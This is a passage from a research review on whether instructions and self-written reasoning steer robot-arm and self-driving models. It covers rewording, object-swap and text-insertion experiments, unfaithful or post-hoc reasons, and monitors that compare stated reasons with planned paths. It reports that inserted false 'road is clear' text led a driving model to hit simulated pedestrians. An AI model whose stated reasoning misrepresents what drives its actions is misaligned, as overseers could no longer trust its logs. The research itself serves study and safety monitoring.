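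Watts and Cui were searching for the phrases with the largest effects, and most of the phrases they tried had smaller ones. That may be why their result seems to conflict with Fei and colleagues' finding that rewording does comparatively little. They tried 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5 and expected about 21 to differ significantly by chance, but chance can't account for a gap of 98 points over 50 attempts at each phrase.

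Watts and Cui also found that π0.5 was more sensitive to wording on the LIBERO tasks it had trained on, where 44% of the pairs differed by at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other LIBERO tasks. Deliberately convoluted instructions cut success from 97% to 47% on the trained tasks but only from 52% to 48% on the others. They suggest that the controller had memorised particular phrasings and responded to language mainly where it had been trained to.

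In the stove example, the action depends on the message, but not in the way its meaning suggests. An engineer who finds "switch on the hot plate" in a log, followed by a failure, would probably check the camera and the gripper before suspecting the instruction, because its wording is clear.

A word that is missing from the robot's training can also produce the wrong action. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe a real robot arm that had to put a screw on a plate. The planner, Google's Gemini 3.0, wrote "Grasp the screw", and the arm picked up a toy corn cob. The planner detected the mistake, wrote "Release the corn", and repeated its instruction. The arm picked up the corn again, and on the next two attempts it picked up a mushroom.

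In this case, the planner described the scene correctly, identified each mistake and asked for the right object every time. The arm let go when told to, so the controller wasn't ignoring every instruction, but it apparently didn't connect the word "screw" with the screw on the table. The log shows the problem only because the planner recognised the corn and the mushroom. If the planner had mistaken them for the screw, the log would have recorded a successful grasp.

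### How a log can match by coincidence

In familiar surroundings, the instruction and the scene usually point to the same action, so a log in which actions match instructions is weak evidence that the instructions had any effect. Suppose the planner in one kitchen specifies the red mug 95% of the time. A controller that ignores the instructions and always takes the red mug will still match 95% of them, and has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of matching 20 in a row. A controller that always follows instructions would match all 20, so a run of 20 matches favours the hypothesis that the controller follows instructions by less than three to one.

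A single entry in which the planner asked for the blue mug and the arm took it would rule out the possibility that the controller always takes the red one. Such entries are the most useful in a log for judging whether the arm follows its instructions, but a robot with a fixed routine may produce hardly any. They are also the cases where following instructions matters most to the user, who may have asked for the blue mug because the red one is still in use.

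Even these entries depend on an accurate report of which mug the arm took. If the perception module describes whatever is in the gripper as "the blue mug" because the instruction said so, the log will again show a match. Checking one of the controller's outputs against another may not help either. Some controllers predict a short video of their next movement, and Li and colleagues found cases where the video and the movement had the same wrong object.

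### Controllers that follow instructions better

These failure rates come mostly from controllers whose training rarely required them to use the instruction. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, note that benchmarks such as LIBERO assign only one task to each layout, though the objects would allow many more. They wrote additional tasks for the same layouts and trained π0.5 on examples of them. Success rose from 0% to 90% with training on a single task, but only from 0% to 28% with training on many. The lower figure is probably the better guide to instruction following, because a controller can learn one new task without learning to tell several apart.

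Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, built scenes in which the image alone can't identify the target. One type of scene has six objects of different kinds, and only the instruction determines which one the arm should lift. After training on 100 examples per type of task, π0.5 was better than three other controllers at reaching objects named by kind or by a property such as colour. It did nearly as well with kinds of objects missing from these examples. Instructions such as "pick the cup behind the bowl" remained difficult for all the controllers tested on them.

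Chen and colleagues went further by changing the instructions used in training. Starting from about 38,000 task descriptions for real robot recordings, they generated nearly two million commands at different levels of detail, from "put the carrot in the pot" to "move left" or "grasp the object at" a given position in the image. The resulting controller completed almost every task when a person could give it any of these commands and revise them every two seconds or more. When Gemini could choose among most of the same kinds of command, average progress on the task with the screw and the plate was 80%, compared with 30% when it could only name the next subtask. When a person gave the commands, those that included positions in the image worked best for unfamiliar objects, which the controller may not recognize by name.

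The percentages from LIBERO therefore shouldn't be applied to every robot. The developers of π0.7 coached it in words through a task that was new to it, so it probably ignores instructions less often than the controllers in the table. But a company that buys a capable controller and trains it further on a few fixed routines in its own building may recreate the conditions of the LIBERO experiments. The company would have to repeat the replacement test after that training, with the objects and phrases that its planner uses.

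A responsive controller still uses the camera to settle details that the command doesn't specify. When Chen and colleagues told theirs to "move left", an empty gripper typically moved left and down, towards an object it could pick up. A gripper already holding an object might move left and up, towards a container. If the command was "move right" and both a carrot and a cube lay on that side, the arm might reach for either. Someone reading the log could then tell why the arm went right, but not why it reached for the carrot instead of the cube.

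## When a robot arm's model writes a plan first, does the text steer the arm?

When given an instruction, some controllers write their own text about the task before producing an action. The same network writes this text and moves the arm, so the text might seem to reflect what determines the action more closely than an outside instruction does.

The best-known design comes from Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, to write a fixed series of notes before every action. They called the notes an embodied chain of thought because the notes cover the positions of the gripper and the objects as well as the plan. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

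| Part | Content | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction, rephrased | Pick up the red mug by its handle. |
| Plan | The steps that remain | Move to the mug, close the gripper, lift. |
| Subtask | The current step and a reason for it | The gripper is empty, so move to the mug. |
| Move | A direction and a reason for it | The mug is to the left, so move left. |
| Gripper | The gripper's position in the image | 140, 62 |
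| Objects | A name and a box for each object | Red mug: 81, 90, 118, 131 |

With notes, the model generates about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, instead of the seven needed for the action alone. On a real arm with the usual camera angle, it succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 44% for a version trained on the same recordings without notes. The notes were therefore functional, in the sense used earlier, but this comparison doesn't show that they steered the arm.

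### Reasons written after the movement

Zawalski and colleagues started from about 60,000 recordings in which people moved a robot arm by remote control. The recordings contained images and movements, usually with an instruction, but no reasons, which the researchers added later with software. One model described the scene and another drew boxes around the objects. A simple program compared the arm's position with its position four steps later and turned the difference into a phrase such as "move left". The researchers then gave Google's Gemini the instruction, the scene description and the list of moves, told it that the robot had already completed the task, and asked it "what reasoning justifies that action choice".

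The training text is therefore written after the movement it explains. Suppose a person had steered the arm left to avoid a kettle, and the scene description omitted the kettle. Gemini would still have to justify "move left", and it would probably write that the mug was on the left. A controller trained on many such examples learns to write reasons that fit a movement but may not be the real reasons for it.

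Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, created the training text for their controller, also called DeepThinkVLA, in a similar way. They picked out the moments in each recording when the gripper opened or closed and had a large model write a description and a subtask for each of those images. Their prompt required every subtask to match the change from one image to the next. A smaller model then wrote the text for the frames in between, which gave 273,465 annotated frames.

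The text could still steer the finished robot, even though it was added to the recordings after the movements, because the running robot produces the text first and its network can use it while producing the movement. Writing the labels in hindsight may even strengthen the text's influence. A "move left" label computed from where the arm went next reveals part of the action that the network has to predict, so the network does better in training if it uses the label. The plan helps less because it mostly repeats what the instruction and the image already show.

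### Correcting the notes

In one failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the model labelled a hammer as the screwdriver in its notes, and the arm reached for the hammer. The wrong label may have caused the arm to reach for the wrong tool, or a single error inside the network may have caused both mistakes. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that their model could write one plan and carry out another, though they found that its actions usually matched its notes.

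Another of their experiments comes closer to an answer. It used the tasks on which the model had done worst, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup, where it succeeded in 32% of attempts. A person could interrupt each attempt once to say what was wrong, for example "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the notes to include the correction, and the robot continued, keeping the new notes fixed for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%.

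The correction reached the network only through the rewritten notes, so they must have influenced the arm. Two models that don't write notes, OpenVLA and Google's RT-2-X, received the same kind of correction as part of their instruction and gained less from it. But the 48-point gain may overstate the effect of the words, because the interruption also froze the notes for five steps. Interrupting the robot and putting its own notes back would have measured the effect of the freeze separately. The experiment also tested only one kind of change, replacing faulty text with better text while the instruction stayed correct.

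### Swapping the objects in the text

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction and the written text separately. They tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short paragraph before each batch of ten actions, on the ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal set, which all share one scene.

Their edit replaces each object's name with another from a fixed list and leaves the other words unchanged. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", and the same edit can change every mention of the stove in the model's own text. They ran 600 attempts under each of four conditions and counted an attempt as a success only if the arm completed the original task.

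| Instruction | Text the model reads before acting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own, unchanged | 97.3% |
| Original | Its own, with the objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Its own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | The text it writes when given the original instruction | 59.3% |

Swapping the objects only in the written text lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points, so the arm did respond to the text. But it still completed the original task in about three-quarters of those attempts. In such an attempt, the log might contain a plan to turn a knob on the cream cheese even though the arm turned on the stove.

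When the instruction was wrong and the model wrote its text from it, the arm almost never succeeded. In the last condition the instruction was equally wrong, but at every step the researchers inserted the text the model would have written from the original instruction and the current image. The success rate rose by 47.8 points (95% confidence interval 32 to 64), with gains on all ten tasks. Only the inserted text still named the original goal. If that text had just repeated what the camera showed, inserting it would have made no difference.

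The gain varied widely by task. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 90% on "turn on the stove", but only from zero to 10% on "put the wine bottle on the rack".

The effect seems to come from which object the text names, not from the text being odd. Trinh and colleagues had earlier tried six other ways of corrupting the text, including shuffled sentences and random tokens, and the object swap did the most damage. If oddness alone disturbed the arm, random tokens should have done more damage than the swap.

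They also reviewed video of five attempts at turning on the stove with swapped text. In three, the text named something that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket, and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm went for the cream cheese. Five attempts can only suggest a pattern, but most names on the list belong to objects missing from this scene, so the 20.8-point average may understate the effect of wrong text that names an object in the scene.

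### Why the right text recovered only part of the loss

Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted in writing that the text, not the instruction, would determine which object the arm went for. The right text should then have made up for nearly all the effect of a wrong instruction, leaving success only 5 to 15 points below normal. Success was actually 38.0 points below normal. They had agreed in advance that a drop as large as the one from swapping the text, which was 20.8 points, would refute their hypothesis, and this drop was well above that threshold.

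The most likely explanation is that the instruction also influences the arm directly, without going through the text. DeepThinkVLA keeps the instruction, the image and the text it has written in the network's input while it produces the movement. The shortfall isn't an exact measure of the instruction's direct influence, because two contradictory texts may also disrupt the network's output in a way that neither would alone.

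The insertion method may also have contributed. It duplicated the markers around the text, and when the researchers re-inserted the model's own text at a single step, the first action changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component. They haven't repeated this check over whole attempts. The extra markers could have altered the size of the differences, but they don't name a goal, so they can't explain why the arm returned to the original goal.

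The four results also show that the instruction and the text can partly stand in for each other. Swapping only the text lowered performance by 20.8 points and swapping only the instruction lowered it by 38.0, a total of 58.8, but swapping both lowered it by 85.8. Changing only the text would therefore underestimate how much the arm relied on it when the instruction was wrong.

The relative influence of the text and the instruction may differ in other controllers. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which a model called GraspVLA received text for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the text in 94.2% of trials and the instructed task in none.

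### Stopping the text early

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measured dependence without putting anything false into the text. They made the model act after only the first *i* parts of its notes and compared that action, *Aᵢ*, with the action it chose after the full notes, *A*:

*dᵢ* = Σ over *k* of | *Aᵢ*(*k*) − *A*(*k*) |

Here *k* indexes the numbers that make up an action. Suppose the arm would move 3 cm left and 1 cm down after the plan alone, but 3 cm left and 4 cm down after the full notes. The distance is 3, so the later notes changed the movement. A distance of zero would mean they had no effect. The distance doesn't measure whether the change matched the content of the notes.

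Duan and colleagues wanted this measure because they were changing when the model writes. The original method took about five seconds per step in their simulations, which is slow for a moving arm. The model spent much of that time rewriting text that had barely changed. In their sample of annotated recordings, only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next on average. Their faster version reuses the previous step's notes and writes the new parts in parallel. For most parts of the notes, its distances stayed close to the original's.

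A still faster version lets the arm act as soon as an action is ready, while the model finishes writing the notes in the background. This cut the time per step to 0.7 seconds, but the distances were generally smaller, so the actions depended less on the notes. Duan and colleagues think the longer delay between text and movement is the cause. This version still succeeded more often than the original, in 77.5% of simulated attempts compared with 70.3%, and in 70% of attempts on a real arm compared with 64%.

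Such a robot's log has to store which version of the notes went into each action. The notes finished at 4.0 seconds may describe a scene from two seconds earlier, and the action taken at 4.0 seconds may have used an older version. Matching text to movement by time stamp alone would therefore sometimes pair an action with notes that the network hadn't used to choose it.

The distance was also small when the model wrote no notes, so its action without them was already close to its action with all of them. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model having started out as OpenVLA, which acts without notes. The result also makes the larger distances harder to interpret. If half the notes move the action further from its final value than no notes do, some of that change may come from the text being unfamiliar and unfinished rather than from its meaning.

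### Text that helps in training but not at run time

A robot can benefit from reasoning text that it never writes. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on the same demonstrations and notes in several ways. They tested the controllers on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and tried the most promising controllers on a real arm.

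| How the controller used the notes | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Learned to write them first, then trained only on movements | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Had them in some training examples, wrote none at run time | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Had them in training and wrote them at run time | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, a controller trained on the notes did almost equally well whether or not it wrote any. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to write the notes gives the network better internal features for choosing movements. Controllers that produced meaningless filler tokens before acting did worse than those that acted immediately, so extra computing time doesn't explain the gain.

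On the real arm, writing the notes still helped. Without them, the controller more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When it had to place something on a raised target, it succeeded in 25% of attempts without notes and 58.3% with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks were narrow enough for the network to learn what the notes would have contained, while the real tasks were more varied. The researchers print examples of notes from successful attempts that contain wrong or invented details.

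DeepThinkVLA's results allow a similar comparison. A version trained without any text averaged 92.7% on LIBERO. A version trained with text scored 96.8% when it wrote the text and 96.5% when it was prevented from writing it. Almost all of the gain came from training, and writing the text added only 0.3 points, so the gain alone doesn't show that the text was guiding the arm.

But text that a controller doesn't need can still steer it. When Yin and colleagues gave the same model random text, its success rate on the Goal tasks fell from 96.8% to 60.2%, although it was 96.0% with no text. That fall is larger than the one Trinh and colleagues found with swapped objects, perhaps because the two teams randomised text differently or tested different versions of the model. In both experiments, the text affected what the model did. Testing whether a controller follows its text therefore requires replacing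 the text, because removing it only shows whether the controller can do without it.

For this reason, Yin and colleagues go too far when they describe such text as decorative until the model has had reinforcement learning. Their main evidence is a simulation with altered joint limits, in which success fell by 32.0 points for the model trained only on examples and by 31.6 for a different model that writes no text. So the text didn't help the arm adapt to an unfamiliar body, but this result doesn't show whether the text can affect which object the arm goes for. After reinforcement learning, success fell by 24.4 points with the text and 27.7 without it, so more than half of the improvement remained when the text was removed.

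The largest study of this kind, *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), used 978,743 recordings with added text. It separated the text into types and trained a model on each. Descriptions of the next movement raised success on a difficult benchmark from 19.0% to 23.1%, while goals, plans and subtasks each lowered it slightly when used alone. This fits the idea that labels computed from the arm's next movements are the most useful part of the text. The goal and the reasons, which someone would most want to find in a log after an accident, helped only in combination with the other types.

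The same study found that a controller that wrote notes before acting eventually got worse as it was trained on more annotated recordings, because errors in the notes carried over into its movements. The study's own model learns from notes in training but acts without writing any, so it leaves no text to log. It succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without the notes.

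### When the scene gives the goal away

Before their main experiment, Trinh and colleagues swapped the object names in DeepThinkVLA's text on all four LIBERO sets. The table gives the loss on each set, along with the loss Yin and colleagues found with random text.

| Set | What identifies the task | Loss with swapped objects | Loss with random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only language, since ten tasks share one scene | 19.3 points | 36.6 points |
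| Spatial | Language, or the starting arrangement | 6.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Long | Mostly the scene, since ten tasks have nine scenes | 4.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Object | Language, or the scene, since each task has its own | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |

The losses are small in three of the sets because the task is usually clear from the image, so a model trained in those scenes can pick the right object even if its text names another. Models that wrote no text showed the same pattern when researchers removed their instructions.

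The comparison covers one model in simulation, and Trinh and colleagues didn't test the differences between the sets for statistical significance. Chen and colleagues' results with raised targets also suggest that text can help when the goal is clear but the movement is unfamiliar.

In the kitchen, the controller's text is most likely to steer the arm when both mugs are on the counter and the user sometimes wants one and sometimes the other. If the arm has practised only with the red mug, "move to the red mug" may accompany a movement that the arm would have made anyway. To find out whether the text steers the arm, an engineer can run the replacement test on the text while leaving the instruction unchanged. Because a correct instruction can hide the text's influence, the engineer should also restore the original text and change the instruction to name the blue mug.

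## Does a driving model's stated reason steer the car?

Some driving models also write a manoeuvre and a reason for it, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", before producing the path the car should follow for the next few seconds. Most research on this text concerns Alpamayo, a family of open models from NVIDIA. One study also tested ORION, a research model with a different design. ORION's text matched its driving more closely than Alpamayo's did, but only Alpamayo's text shifted the driving toward what it stated.

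### How the text reaches the path

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA describes the first version. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes about 40 tokens of text. A second network, the path decoder, produces 64 points for the car to pass through, one for every tenth of a second. The decoder starts from random noise and refines it into a path over several steps, each time using the first network's internal numbers for the images, the motion and the text. The text can therefore influence the path, but the images can also influence it without going through the text.

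ORION runs its language model four times for each plan. In the first three runs, the model describes the scene, lists the important objects and recommends an action with reasons. Each answer becomes part of the input to the next run. In the fourth, the model processes the images and all three answers together, and another network turns the resulting internal numbers into a path. Here too, the images can affect the path without going through the stated reasons.

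Like the robot arms, Alpamayo learned its reasons from recordings of past actions, in this case by drivers. For each of 700,000 clips, people and large models such as GPT-5 picked out possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, used the next six seconds to establish what the driver did, and wrote a sentence connecting the two. Taking causes only from before the decision kept later events out of the stated reasons, but the sentences are still outsiders' guesses at why the driver acted.

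NVIDIA then trained a small version further with reinforcement learning. Another model graded the reasoning against the reference text. When training rewarded only this grade, it rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between text and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Agreement rose to 0.85 when NVIDIA added a second reward, given when a simple program found that the action in the text matched the car's planned speed and steering. A model can get this reward by letting the text guide the path, but also by writing text that predicts the path it would have produced anyway.

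### ORION brakes for the wrong words

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested ORION and two versions of Alpamayo in the CARLA driving simulator. Each test scene contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a red light. To measure whether the text agreed with the planned speed, the researchers had three language models classify each text as a call to speed up, hold speed or slow down, and had a program classify the planned speed the same way. When the text or the planned speed was ambiguous, they accepted any reasonable reading.

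ORION's text and driving agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 had similar agreement in some scenes, but its agreement fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to timing, because the car slowed early and the model still output text saying the car should slow down when it was already crawling.

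ORION's high agreement didn't come from careful reasoning. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of its texts mentioned things that weren't there, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Of 126 sets of answers checked by hand, 14.3% contained contradictions.

The researchers then replaced ORION's text at every step of a drive on an empty city street. The new text was one that ORION had written as it braked on a different drive, but it described a clear road and recommended maintaining speed. It shortened the distance that the car planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The average reduction was 0.429 metres when the researchers shuffled the text's words, and 0.846 metres when they replaced the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated over and over.

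The table gives averages over more drives on the same street, nine for ORION and seven for Alpamayo 1.5. A minus sign means the car planned to travel a shorter distance.

| Inserted text | ORION, next 3 s | Alpamayo 1.5, next 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text, put back | 0.00 m | 0.00 m |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.17 m | +0.08 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | +0.19 m | −0.35 m |
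| Stop for a red light | +0.22 m | Not tested |
| ORION's text from a braking moment | −0.43 m | Not tested |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m | Not tested |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m | Not tested |

The first row is the control described earlier. ORION planned to go further when the text was an instruction to stop. With these texts inserted throughout a drive, it averaged more than 8 metres per second, compared with 6.45 normally. Text length also affected the planned distance, which increased slightly with three repetitions of "depicts" and fell by 3.7 metres with 150.

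ORION's text therefore affects the car, but not through its meaning, so the text is epiphenomenal in the sense defined earlier. The text and the driving agree because both follow from the same images, much as messages from Lowe and colleagues' agents predicted the senders' own actions. Without the shuffled version, the 0.437-metre drop could have been mistaken for evidence that ORION's reasoning guides its driving.

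### Alpamayo's text moves the car but doesn't always win

Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover less ground when the inserted text said to stop, and more when it said to accelerate. The effect of the stop texts built up as the car drove. After 5.9 seconds with a text about a stationary car in the lane, it was 20.1 metres behind its usual position (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0), a gap of about a third of the route. With the text about a pedestrian, it was 14.9 metres behind. The acceleration text made no reliable difference over the same drive.

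The acceleration text had a larger effect on a suburban street where Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck. Without it, the model failed to finish the route in all four attempts, while generating text about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. With the text inserted, it finished all four times.

A driving model's stated reason can influence the car's actions even if the two often don't match. A text can shorten every planned path by 35 centimetres, yet the car will still speed up if the images push the plan strongly enough towards speeding up.

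Nguyen and colleagues tested this competition by placing obstacles on the road and inserting text that said the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without the inserted text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four out of four attempts and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the text had no effect. They conclude that the text can override the camera only when the obstacle is visually less prominent. Four attempts are too few to show whether the pedestrian's position mattered, but the contrast with the stopped car is clear.

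The older Alpamayo R1 responded in the same directions, but more weakly. The pedestrian text shortened its plan by about 4 centimetres and the stationary-car text by about 7. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which the R1 version they tested lacked. They may be right, but NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) also lists a new underlying vision-language model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

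A more serious caveat is that Alpamayo learned from real camera footage but was tested on CARLA's computer graphics, because licence restrictions kept the researchers from using data similar to its training footage. A model that gets less from its cameras probably relies more on its text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of Alpamayo's responses as upper limits. ORION learned from CARLA, so the two models also differ in how familiar the test images were. Unfamiliar images could explain why Alpamayo's text had such a large effect, but not why the effect matched what the text said or why ORION responded to shuffled words.

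### False reasons and missing manoeuvres

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 on images closer to its training data, using a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. They did not alter the text. They collected 150 texts with their paths, a set they call DriveAlignBench, and judged by hand whether each text was reliable and whether the path matched it.

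To count as reliable, a text had to describe the scene correctly, propose a safe manoeuvre and give a reason that supported it. Fifty texts (33.3%) failed, 43 of them because they contained claims that were false or unsupported by the images. One text included an instruction to keep a distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

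Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't perform the stated manoeuvre, so only 74 of the original 150, just under half, were both reliable and carried out. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 matching ones (3%). One person labelled most of the pairs, and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so these percentages aren't estimates for ordinary driving.

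A mismatch between the text and the path can be a useful warning whether or not the text influences the path. In these cases, the text named a safe manoeuvre, but the path was different. Yu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that gives the text and a numerical description of the path to another model, which judges whether the two match.

The judge often made mistakes on bends when it had only coordinates. In one case, the text said to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of straight ahead because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car had moved left as the text said, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

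When the researchers added the car's position in its lane, the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms among the 74 matching pairs. Without that information, it found 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. It was less precise as a safety alarm, flagging seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe paths it missed matched their texts, so a check for agreement could not be expected to find them.

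Speed is another obstacle, since the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. One language model took a median of 3.75 seconds to judge each plan. A model that outputs scores instead of text took about a tenth of a second, but raised 22 false alarms.

### Taking the reasoning away

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues argue that driving models learn to plan without using their reasoning. They trained versions of an open vision-language model on about 50,000 examples from real drives. The full version received camera images and a text listing the car's speed, recent positions and route, then wrote its reasoning followed by its path. Other versions lacked one or more of these parts. The scores below are for three seconds of simulated driving, and higher is better.

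| Images | Motion and route | Written reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 92.6 |
| No | Yes | No | 92.5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 79.2 |

The reasoning made almost no difference, but neither did the images. A car's motion usually changes little over three seconds, so a model can do well by extending the car's recent motion. Because a model can pass this test without cameras, the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps in difficult situations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that training with reasoning cut path errors by 4.8% on ordinary test scenes and by about 12% on challenging ones.

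As with the robot arms, a driving model that can plan without its written reasoning may still follow that reasoning when it's there. Song and colleagues found that when their model wrote its path, 19% of its attention in the final layer went to the reasoning and 27% to the text about motion and route. They conclude that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected". But 19% isn't negligible, and attention doesn't measure how much the reasoning influenced the path.

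Another of their tests gives better evidence. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement in the input, so that a car that had come from the left appeared to have come from the right. The planned direction also reversed, but the written reasoning often still argued for a left turn while the path went right.

### Fog, noise and unchanged text

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, studied whether changes in the text could warn that a path had become unreliable. They added fog, noise or brightness changes to the images from 1,996 recorded scenes and ran Alpamayo R1 with and without these changes. The text changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. When it did, the path deviated from the original by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when every word stayed the same. In one example, an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead changed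 to one to keep to the lane because nothing needed attention.

These distances are larger than the typical gap at each point of the path, because the paper's formula adds the squared gaps at all 64 points and takes the square root of the total. Dividing by eight, the square root of 64, gives a typical gap of about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a change in the text as an alarm. It caught 65% of the paths that deviated by more than 5 metres on their measure and gave false alarms for 10% of the others. They call these deviations unsafe, but 5 metres on this measure corresponds to a typical gap of only about 0.6 metres. Under the heaviest noise, the false-alarm rate rose to 27%. The alarm also needs a clear version of the same image for comparison, which a car driving through fog doesn't have.

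The paper acknowledges that the link between text and path is a correlation and that both may depend on the same internal features. Using a fixed random seed may also have strengthened the correlation. The path decoder starts from random noise, and if the software generates that noise after choosing the words, changing the length of the text also changes the noise. The path could then change even if the decoder ignored the text.

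Preventing the model from writing its reasoning raised its average path error on undisturbed images from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. The text therefore seems to help the model plan its path, although part of the increase may arise because the model wasn't trained to work without it.

### When "faithful" only means that both changed

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo R1 on 100 recorded clips, three times each with different random seeds. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, the average of a score for naming the right objects and a score for matching the car's action. The object score is probably too harsh, because it counts a pedestrian as missed if they are within 30 metres along the road and 15 metres to either side and the text doesn't mention them. NVIDIA trained the model to mention only what influences the decision, so the missed pedestrians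 in some of the 94 scenes may just have been people on the pavement.

The paper also proposes a formal criterion. With *R* for the reasoning, *T* for the path and *X* for the input, a perfectly faithful model should satisfy:

*I*( *R* ; *T* | *X* ) ≈ 0

The criterion requires that once we know the input, the text gives no further information about the path. But a model that wrote a random proverb before every manoeuvre would meet it. The criterion can also reject text that completely controls the car. Suppose that in one scene with an amber light, a model writes "stop" half the time and "go" half the time, and the car always does what is written. The model fails because the text then provides one full bit of information about the path beyond what the scene provides.

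The completeness condition of Jia and colleagues, described earlier, orders the variables more usefully. Here it is *I*(*X*; *T* | *R*) ≈ 0, which at least measures how much the text leaves out.

Mayumu and colleagues' main experiment blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of their area. They sorted 265 results by what changed.

| Text | Path | Their label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
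| Changed | Changed | Faithful | 221 |
| Same | Changed | Silent failure | 38 |
| Changed | Same | Reason-only shift | 5 |
| Same | Same | Robust | 1 |

A result is labeled "faithful" if the text and the car's driving both changed, even if the changes were unrelated. For example, the label would apply if the text went from "slow for the cyclist" to "keep lane" while the car began to brake harder.

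In 88 of the 100 clips, the text also varied across the three runs on identical images. At least two of the three pairs of runs must differ in each of those clips, so two runs on the same images would give different texts between 59% and 88% of the time. After the blurring and covering, the text differed in 85% of cases, so random variation could account for much of the "faithful" group unless the researchers used the same seed for both runs in each comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj did fix the seed, and their disturbances changed the text in only 17% to 53% of cases. Rerunning the undisturbed clips with new seeds and sorting the results the same way would show how many "faithful" cases arise by chance.

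The 38 silent failures are more informative. The path changed in 38 of the 39 cases where the text stayed the same, and unchanged text can't explain why the path changed. "Failure" may be too strong a word, because the paper doesn't state how large a change had to be to count, and some of the changes may come from the decoder's random noise. But identical sentences in this model's log can accompany different paths, and a reader who has only the log can't tell that the paths differed.

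### Why the rates for one model family differ

The four studies that measured agreement between Alpamayo's text and its driving used different versions of the model and different rules.

| Study | Version | How it judged agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1* | A small R1, before and after the agreement reward | Program matching both speed and steering | 62%, then 85% |
| Mayumu and colleagues | R1 | Keywords in the text and fixed thresholds for the path | 48% |
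| Nguyen and colleagues | 1.5 | Language models for the text and a program for speed only | 13% to 100%, by scene and distance |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5 | Human judgement, for reliable texts only | 74% |

The rules for judging whether the text matches the car's motion can by themselves reverse a result. Suppose the text says "slow down" and a car travelling at 3 metres per second brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. Nguyen and colleagues would count this as agreement because the planned speed is slightly lower than the current one, but Mayumu and colleagues would count it as a mismatch because they require a deceleration of more than 1 metre per second squared.

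The studies also used different scenes. Nguyen and colleagues used computer graphics with one important feature at a time, Yu and colleagues used varied reconstructions of real roads, and Mayumu and colleagues used recorded clips. Training matters too. Yu and colleagues report that Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths while its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. None of these studies tested Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026.

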